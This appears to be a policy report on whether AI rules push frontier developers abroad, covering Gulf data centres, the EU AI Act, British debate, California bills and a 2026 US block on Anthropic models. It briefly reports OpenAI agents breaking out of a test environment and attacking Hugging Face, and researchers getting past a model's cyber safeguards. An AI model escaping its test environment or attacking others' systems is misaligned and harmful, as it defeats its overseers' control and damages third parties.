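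Saudi Arabia's main data center project belongs to Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. The company said its work was on schedule. It is unclear how much computing power Humain already has running, so the planned 6 gigawatts should not be compared with the operating capacity of American sites.

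The Gulf can offer developers money as well as land and energy. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, writes that OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies, and that regional funds are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. But energy is limited, and at full size the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

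War has made the region riskier. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. People familiar with the project told Reuters that most of it would now probably be spread across the country, and that officials were considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

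Spreading out the computing power would protect it from a single attack, but make it harder to use for one large training run. Such a run could still be possible, since Amazon also spreads Anthropic's cluster over several states. The larger problem for developers is that an attack could interrupt training or destroy chips they could not quickly replace.

### What attracted developers to these sites

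Getting power quickly seems to have mattered more than its price. At least three of OpenAI's seven American sites will use their own gas plants to avoid long queues for a grid connection, which Epoch AI expects to save time but raise costs. Anthropic has also planned sites with dedicated gas generation, and some of its contracts make it pay fuel costs without a cap. Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre provider's power purchases.

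Musk's company went further to save time. In 2024 it took over a closed appliance factory in Memphis and installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days. For Colossus 2, it put gas turbines over the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests that it may have done so to get permission to run them sooner. If so, this was a small-scale version of what opponents of licensing predict, because the company avoided a slower regulator by moving the regulated equipment a short distance without moving the data centre.

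A licensing law could create a similar incentive if it caused long delays. Developers pay extra for gas plants to save a few months, so they might also pay extra to train in another country if approval took that long. But they would need a foreign site that was ready to use, because building one could take longer than the delay they wanted to avoid. Many of the sites on Epoch AI's map take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

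Land matters because these sites are so large. Amazon built New Carlisle on 1,200 acres of farmland, and the second OpenAI site in Texas covers about the same area. Access to chips matters as much, and it often makes a developer's choice of site depend on its suppliers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its computing suppliers also need capacity for their own AI products. It also says that customer demand consistently exceeds the computing power it has. A company in that position has a strong reason to accept the first suitable site a supplier can provide.

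There is less evidence that subsidies or local customers influenced where models were trained. In 2024, a development authority in Fulton County, Georgia, approved a bond resolution for a $700 million investment in AI training hardware by Musk's X Corp. Local authorities often use such bonds to reduce a company's taxes, but the resulting site drew only about 17 megawatts. Local customers are a better explanation for the Emirati project than for the American ones, because a developer can train a model far from its users.

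Law is harder to separate from the other reasons. OpenAI cited both regulation and energy costs in Britain, and its American sites offered both permissive copyright law and large amounts of power, so we cannot tell from their location how much each factor influenced the choice.

The United States did not require a licence for frontier training when workers began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024, at Abilene in May 2024 and at Colossus 2 in February 2025. None of the American builders was choosing between a country with a frontier licence and one without. The concentration of sites in the United States is good evidence of what attracts training, but little evidence of how developers would respond to a strict licence. Even if the American government's actions in June 2026 changed a developer's plans, the change might not show in operating sites until 2027 or later.

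### Local votes against data centres

American communities have begun to reject data centres for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Voters opposed them in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

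OpenAI's projects had already met opposition. Lordstown, Ohio, where its partners plan a small data centre, banned future data centres. Residents also opposed OpenAI's Michigan site.

Developers have tried to make their sites more acceptable. At least six of OpenAI's seven sites will use closed cooling systems that do not evaporate water. Anthropic has promised to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centres. Companies accept the cost of these measures because they still want to build in the United States.

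A developer can avoid a local data centre ban by building in another county or state, but it could not avoid a national licence that way. However, if local refusals became common enough to delay construction across the country, they could push new data centres abroad even without a licensing law.

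## Whether access to the European market makes developers comply

The European Union has few large data centres, so it would have little influence over frontier training if it regulated only what happens on its own territory. But it has about 450 million mostly prosperous consumers, and its AI Act imposes duties on any developer that offers them a general-purpose model. If access to this market is enough to make developers comply, they should accept those duties rather than withhold models from Europeans that they release elsewhere.

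### What the AI Act requires

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Every provider must document the model's design, training data, computing and energy use, and show these records to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

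The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models about as capable as the most advanced. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. A developer that reaches the frontier with less computation is therefore less likely to avoid the heavier duties than it would be under a law with only a fixed threshold.

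The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but only if the models carry no systemic risk. No provider has to wait for approval, so we can learn little from Europe's experience about the delays a licence could cause.

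The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the same ceiling applies to a provider that refuses to supply information or give access to its model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. For Anthropic, the ceiling would be about $2 billion if it earned revenue for a full year at its third-quarter 2026 pace. If Europe supplied a fifth of that revenue (a hypothetical share), the maximum fine would equal 15 percent of a year's European sales. If those sales earned a profit margin above 15 percent, leaving Europe would cost Anthropic more in one year than paying the maximum fine once, and the loss would recur every year.

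The EU published a law amending the Act on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission had proposed it partly to postpone the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The amendment kept the main duties for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, updated to 27 July, still contains the 10^25 presumption. According to a European Parliament summary, the amendment also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model.

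### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's new powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

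The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The next month Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

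It is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will enforce the AI Act. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. A few months without fines under the AI Act would therefore be weak evidence that the Commission had become unwilling to enforce it.

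American pressure could weaken enforcement of the AI Act without any company leaving the European market. A developer that dislikes the Act can ask the US government for help and keep its European customers. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

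### Why training abroad does not avoid the duties

*Article 2* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers that offer models in the EU "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A developer that trains in Texas or Abu Dhabi therefore has the same duties as one that trains in Paris, and a foreign provider must usually appoint a representative in the EU.

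The Act's duties are weakest before a model is released. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission says that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a foreign company used only for its own research would probably fall outside the Act.

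This gap may matter for the 2026 incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company could argue that this was testing before release, and the Commission could answer that the test had moved into the real world.

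The Act's reach is also uncertain on copyright. Under *Recital 106*, any provider offering a model in the EU should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place. The stated purpose is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules. This would rule out what Google did when it scanned books in the United States and let Europeans search them.

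In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, the legal scholar João Pedro Quintais doubts that the recital can do this. A recital explains a law's purpose but cannot create duties. Copyright is also territorial, so American law governs copying that takes place in the United States. A developer that did all its copying there lawfully and later sold the model in Europe would not have infringed European copyright. Quintais thinks the Commission could allege at most a breach of the AI Act, and he finds it odd to punish a company for ignoring copyright rules that did not apply to it.

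Other scholars disagree with Quintais. He cites Eleonora Rosati, who argues that EU law can apply to copying abroad when the copying is essential to a model that people use in the EU. If Quintais is right, a developer still has a reason to gather and copy its training data outside Europe, even though it must test and document the model wherever it trains. He suggests that developers could instead promise to follow the European standard everywhere, as an early draft of the EU's Code of Practice proposed.

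### Predicting how developers will respond

A developer facing European rules can follow them worldwide, build a separate version for Europe, launch there later than elsewhere, or withhold the product there.

Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, argues that companies tend to follow EU rules worldwide when five conditions hold:

- The EU market is large enough that companies do not want to lose it.
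- The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those of other large markets.
- The rules govern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, as opposed to capital.
- Companies find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

Frontier models meet most of these conditions fairly well. Europe is a rich market, and its consumers will not move abroad to get access to a chatbot. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The AI Office has a small staff, so its capacity to enforce those rules is less certain.

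Whether one worldwide product is cheaper depends on the duty. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung looked at how early in development a company would have to split its product in two. Suppose that training a separate model for Europe would cost $1 billion, while testing and documenting a single model to European standards would cost $30 million. The developer will train one model and test it properly. Suppose instead that a rule requires a chatbot to forget its European users' conversations. Applying it everywhere might cost the developer $50 million in lost business, while a setting that applied only in Europe might cost $5 million. Here the developer will build the European version. (All four figures are invented.)

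In 2022, before the rules for general-purpose models took their final form, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the Act were likely to change products outside Europe, especially the high-risk systems of large American companies. Applied to frontier models, their reasoning suggests that developers will test, document and secure their models to one standard worldwide, but vary features and the use of personal data by region. It also suggests that they will launch late when they are unsure what the law requires, and will withhold a product for long only if it earns little in Europe or if complying would damage their business elsewhere.

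### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

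Signing the code is voluntary, but *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Google signed while warning that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, and that xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". These complaints make the signatures somewhat better evidence that developers comply to keep access to the European market, because companies accepted rules they disliked.

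A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but Meta kept offering its AI assistant in Europe. Christoph expects companies that don't sign to receive more requests for information.

The missing Chinese signatures are harder to interpret, because the companies may comply by other means or not at all. A developer with little revenue in Europe has less to lose, and a fine based on worldwide turnover is difficult to collect from a company with no European assets. Making market access conditional on compliance is therefore likely to influence Chinese developers less than American ones.

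The signatures also do not prove that European law changed how companies develop models. CSIS finds the same four core duties in the Code, in American state laws and in voluntary commitments that leading developers made in Seoul in May 2024: to assess risks, reduce them, adopt a safety framework and publish it. In July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This fits the prediction of a single worldwide standard, but the companies had promised much of that standard before the Code existed.

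### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

European users have repeatedly had to wait for AI products. The law behind the wait was usually something other than the AI Act.

| Product | Main legal issue | What the company did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy | OpenAI blocked Italian users in March 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator | Service returned in April 2023 |
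| Google Bard | Privacy | Google left the EU out of a launch in about 180 countries in May 2023 | EU launch in July 2023 |
| Meta AI assistant | Privacy | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024 | A text-only version arrived in March 2025 |
| Llama models that process images | Probably privacy | Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU in September 2024 | Llama 4 had the same exclusion in April 2025 |
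| Apple Intelligence | Competition | Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back the features in the EU | iPhones and iPads in the EU received them in spring 2025 |
| Sora video generator | No law clearly identified | OpenAI left out the EU and Britain in December 2024 | Both received it in February 2025 |

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, so none of these products can have been late because its developer was already bound by them. Developers might have held products back in anticipation, but the specific disputes were about other laws. The privacy cases arose under the General Data Protection Regulation, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires large technology companies to open parts of their products to competitors. Apple made the same argument in September 2025, when it held back live translation on AirPods earphones in the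 EU. The feature arrived that December.

The Commission used the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, when it formally investigated Musk's Grok chatbot over sexualised images in January 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. An opponent of AI licensing who blames AI regulation for every European delay is combining the effects of at least four laws.

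Most of the delays lasted one to ten months. They seem to have harmed European users more than developers, who were earning money elsewhere and could launch in Europe once they settled the dispute. Companies often made changes to gain access to the market. OpenAI gave Italians more information about its use of personal data and a way to object to it, and Meta launched its assistant without training it on European users' data.

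Llama is the main exception. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from Europe because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's concern was how privacy law applied to training on European users' data, not the AI Act. Meta gave Llama away, so it lost few direct sales by excluding European developers. This fits the prediction that companies will withhold products that earn little in Europe. European consumers could still use services that other companies had built with the models.

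Tencent, a Chinese company, also gives away open-weight models, but several of the licences for its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Since Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, that law cannot fully explain the exclusions. The terms may do little to stop people from downloading the models, but they discourage businesses from building products on them.

These exclusions show a weakness in regulating open-weight models through market access, since a developer may give up the market on paper while its model spreads there anyway. The Commission's guidelines partly address this. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, the Commission can treat the second company as the provider. But that company may know little about the model's training, so it would struggle to document it.

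### Altman's remark about leaving Europe

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He objected to a draft that might have classed systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". The company later opened offices in several EU countries and signed the Code in full.

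The rules that the EU adopted were milder for OpenAI than the ones Altman had criticised. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the Act, and the final version did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk. Opponents of regulation sometimes cite Altman's remark as evidence that strict rules drive developers away, while supporters cite his retreat as evidence that such threats are empty. Both overlook the change in the law. His threat may have been a bluff, or it may have helped to soften the rules enough that OpenAI had no need to leave.

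### Britain's weaker bargaining position

On 6 December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release and said that no single country could pass such a law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

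The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Three weeks earlier, the parliamentary committee he chairs had published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which criticised Britain's reliance on voluntary cooperation. The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, require incident reports or stop a deployment. It acknowledged that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. Byrne's reply is consistent with this, because Britain can set conditions on domestic sales without controlling laboratories abroad.

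Reynolds's claim that one country cannot pass such a law is hard to defend as a point about legal power. His own government seemed to be seeking something similar. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause for a cyber security bill that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their products. This power is milder than a duty to test every model, because ministers could choose whether to use it, but both would apply to foreign developers.

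His worry about losing access is more serious, because Byrne's reply does not show that developers would accept Parliament's terms. Britain has about 69 million people, less than a sixth of the EU's population. If Britain copied the EU's duties, developers would have little new work, since they could reuse their European tests and documents. But CSIS notes that the AI Act does not require outside evaluation, so the testing duty that Reynolds rejected would go further than the European rules and require extra work for a much smaller market.

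Suppose, again using invented figures, that a developer makes a profit of $500 million a year in Britain before British testing rules are introduced, and that the tests cost it $20 million a year and delay each model by three months. If each model earns its profit evenly over the six months before a successor replaces it, the delay halves the developer's British profit. After paying for the tests, the developer would still make $230 million a year by staying, so Britain would be more likely to get frontier models three months late than to lose them.

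A company might still refuse the terms if it feared that larger countries would copy them, or if it could not comply in one country without weakening its product everywhere. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada after Parliament passed a law that would have made it pay publishers, and the block was still in place two years later. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users after the government reportedly demanded access to encrypted data. Both companies withdrew a feature from a medium-sized market but kept offering their other products there. A frontier developer could similarly withhold its most capable model from Britain and keep selling older ones.

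Britain also risks losing early access to AI models, which the EU never had to the same degree. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some leading models before release with the developers' permission, and officials fear that it could lose early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Byrne's committee considers voluntary access unreliable because a developer can withdraw it at any time. A legal right of access would solve that problem for models that a company wanted to sell in Britain. If the company launched in the United States first, however, British testers might not see the model until Americans were already using it.

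## How developers responded to California's laws and the 2026 federal block on a model

A company can leave California much more easily than it can leave the United States. If it moves to Texas, its staff don't need visas, its chips don't cross a customs border, and its customers are still in the same national market. So if AI rules drive developers away, the effect should appear in California before it appears in any country. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and the state legislature has passed two bills aimed at companies like them. In June 2026 the federal government went further than either bill and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

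### The predictions made against SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety and security protocols. The state's attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models would have shared enforcement. Developers would not have needed the state's permission to train or release a model.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener that August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, predicted that it would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He also endorsed a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

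Incorporating outside California would have achieved little, because, as Wiener pointed out at the time, the bill would cover any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Anthropic, for example, is already a Delaware company. Kwon did not estimate how many people would leave. He spent most of his letter arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the gravest risks concern national security. A federal law might give developers a reason to move abroad, but not from California to Texas.

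On the day OpenAI sent its letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) notes that Anthropic had helped to shape the amendments. The two competitors, based in the same city, disagreed about the bill, so OpenAI's forecast was not the settled view of the industry.

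Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, criticising its focus on the largest models, according to KQED. The bill never took effect, so the forecast remains untested.

### SB 53 and similar state laws

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish the frameworks they use to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. 404 Media describes it as covering AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts the start-ups that could move most easily.

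Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill, SB 1047. Amodei had worried that the precise tests in SB 1047 would soon be outdated. Before SB 53 existed, OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so leaving California to avoid the law would have saved them little.

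California had little frontier training to lose, because developers had put their largest data centres in other states before SB 53 took effect.

Other states have since adopted similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026. As more states pass such laws, a developer gains less by leaving California, though it could still move to a state without one.

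None of these laws lets a state hold back a model until officials approve it, so SB 53 is a weak test of licensing. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a 2026 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the sponsors of the three laws asked leading companies to agree among themselves to pace development until safety research caught up. The sponsors would have had less need for such an agreement if their own laws could slow development.

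### Why OpenAI discussed leaving California

In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving the state. The discussions were about charity law and what the company would do if California prevented its restructuring. OpenAI began as a non-profit and wanted to put a new for-profit company at the centre of its business. The Decoder reports that a $19 billion funding deal depended on the change, which a group of foundations, charities and unions was trying to block.

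OpenAI said it had "no plans to leave" California, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). Moving might not have freed it from oversight by the state's attorney general, who also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

In an October memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the restructuring. OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the non-profit and the new company in California, and said it would hire more people and expand its offices there. It must give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move either headquarters out of the state. The commitment to stay is subject to the directors' legal duties.

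OpenAI made this commitment about four weeks after SB 53 became law, when it knew what the law would require. It had considered leaving over a dispute worth $19 billion, and it stayed once it got the restructuring it wanted. The reported discussions support the view that companies consider moving when a government threatens something very valuable to them, but do not show that safety rules led OpenAI to consider leaving.

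### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

The federal government's actions in June 2026 came much closer to licensing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order for a voluntary system of model testing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them for everyone |
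| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Anthropic's models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 9 July | OpenAI's date for the public release of GPT-5.6 |

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Because the tests measure what a model can do, a developer could not avoid coverage by training with less computation. The order specified that nothing in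 this part authorised mandatory licensing or permitting for new models.

The block on Anthropic came ten days later. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main computing suppliers, found a way past some of those safeguards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026), the administration first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models.

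*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the probable legal basis for the block. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The government had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

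It is less clear that the law covers ordinary customers. When people use Fable over the internet, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. The U.S. House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover such use.

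Anthropic withdrew both models within hours because it could not check its users' nationalities in real time. The company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the reported weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. David Sacks said instead that the weakness made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

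Anthropic regained access partly by changing its product. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The same post states that all the models Anthropic tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit that had alarmed officials. If so, the federal block did little to keep that capability from attackers.

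### Why analysts call this licensing in practice

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had, for the first time, asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. The request was voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to release the model first to a small group of customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder.

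Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike the order to Anthropic. But OpenAI responded less than two weeks after Anthropic had turned down a request and lost access to two models. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". It accepted the limits because it thought doing so was the best route to a wide release.

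Government scientists then tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer their questions. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the company had received a "green light". A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (8 July 2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

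Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the official position no longer matters much. If the government can force any model it considers too dangerous off the market, developers need its consent in practice. The article calls this "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after the release, without agreed tests or thresholds. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, likewise describes "essentially a licensing regime", though officials deny it is one.

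The licensing label fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable. OpenAI waited while the government examined its model, much as it would under a deployment licence. Anthropic had already released Fable, so its case was closer to a product recall. Neither company had the published criteria, deadline or right of appeal that a proper licensing law would normally provide. In October, Lawfare was still calling the system "de facto" licensing, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not released its framework.

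### British offers to Anthropic

Britain had begun trying to attract Anthropic months before the block, after a dispute unrelated to safety rules for models. In February Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, then wrote to Amodei offering a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". The passages that City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* quotes from the letter are about expanding the company's work in the city, although the headline suggests relocation.

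Britain's national government then prepared proposals for Anthropic that ranged from a larger London office to a dual stock-market listing, according to an April report relayed by Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026). The prime minister's office backed the effort, and officials planned to present the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May, according to National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*.

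Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain, according to AI News, so it could grow there without leaving San Francisco. The reported proposals did not include the gigawatts of computing power that training would require. They show that a foreign government will try to benefit from a dispute between a developer and its home government. They are weaker evidence that light regulation attracts developers, because Britain was offering stability to a company that wanted limits on how its models were used.

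Anthropic, meanwhile, challenged the Pentagon's supply-chain label in American courts. A federal judge ruled that the label could not be enforced, finding that the government seemed to be punishing the company, and the Pentagon appealed. Companies have less reason to leave a country over a decision they can challenge in its courts.

### Rival models and calls for independence

The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the block, advertising access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on one from Alibaba. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) consider both releases, and the Japanese model that Sakana advertised as free of export-control risk, to be responses to the block.

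The block could have affected only the timing and advertising of GLM-5.2's release, since Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight and would presumably have released it anyway. But the block gave foreign developers a sales argument against every American competitor. Even the American defence contractor Palantir published a post urging its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

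Kahn reports that after the block, many more businesses, including American ones, began talking about open models, and customers realised they needed a fallback. He gives no figures for how many switched. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that more than 80 cyber security leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls because they wanted access to Anthropic's models back. Anthropic's revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter, which began on the day it restored access, so it is also unlikely that large numbers of customers left. Some may still have arranged a second supplier, and this evidence doesn't show whether Chinese models will gain from this over several years.

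Governments also reacted. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, used the affair to warn against having only "one option". In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether Britain's dependence on American technology now threatened national security. The government's spokeswoman answered that Britain needed strengths of its own that other countries could not do without. By July, advisers to Andy Burnham, then the likely next British prime minister, were drafting a strategy to reduce reliance on large American technology companies.

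The block strengthened an existing push outside the United States to depend less on foreign technology suppliers. The European Union had launched its "tech sovereignty" plan earlier in June, and British MPs had raised similar worries in April. But foreign governments could not have an alternative to American AI ready by July. Anton Leicht told Axios that Chinese open models would make an attractive backup for some uses, though no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider.

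### Whether any developer moved staff or training

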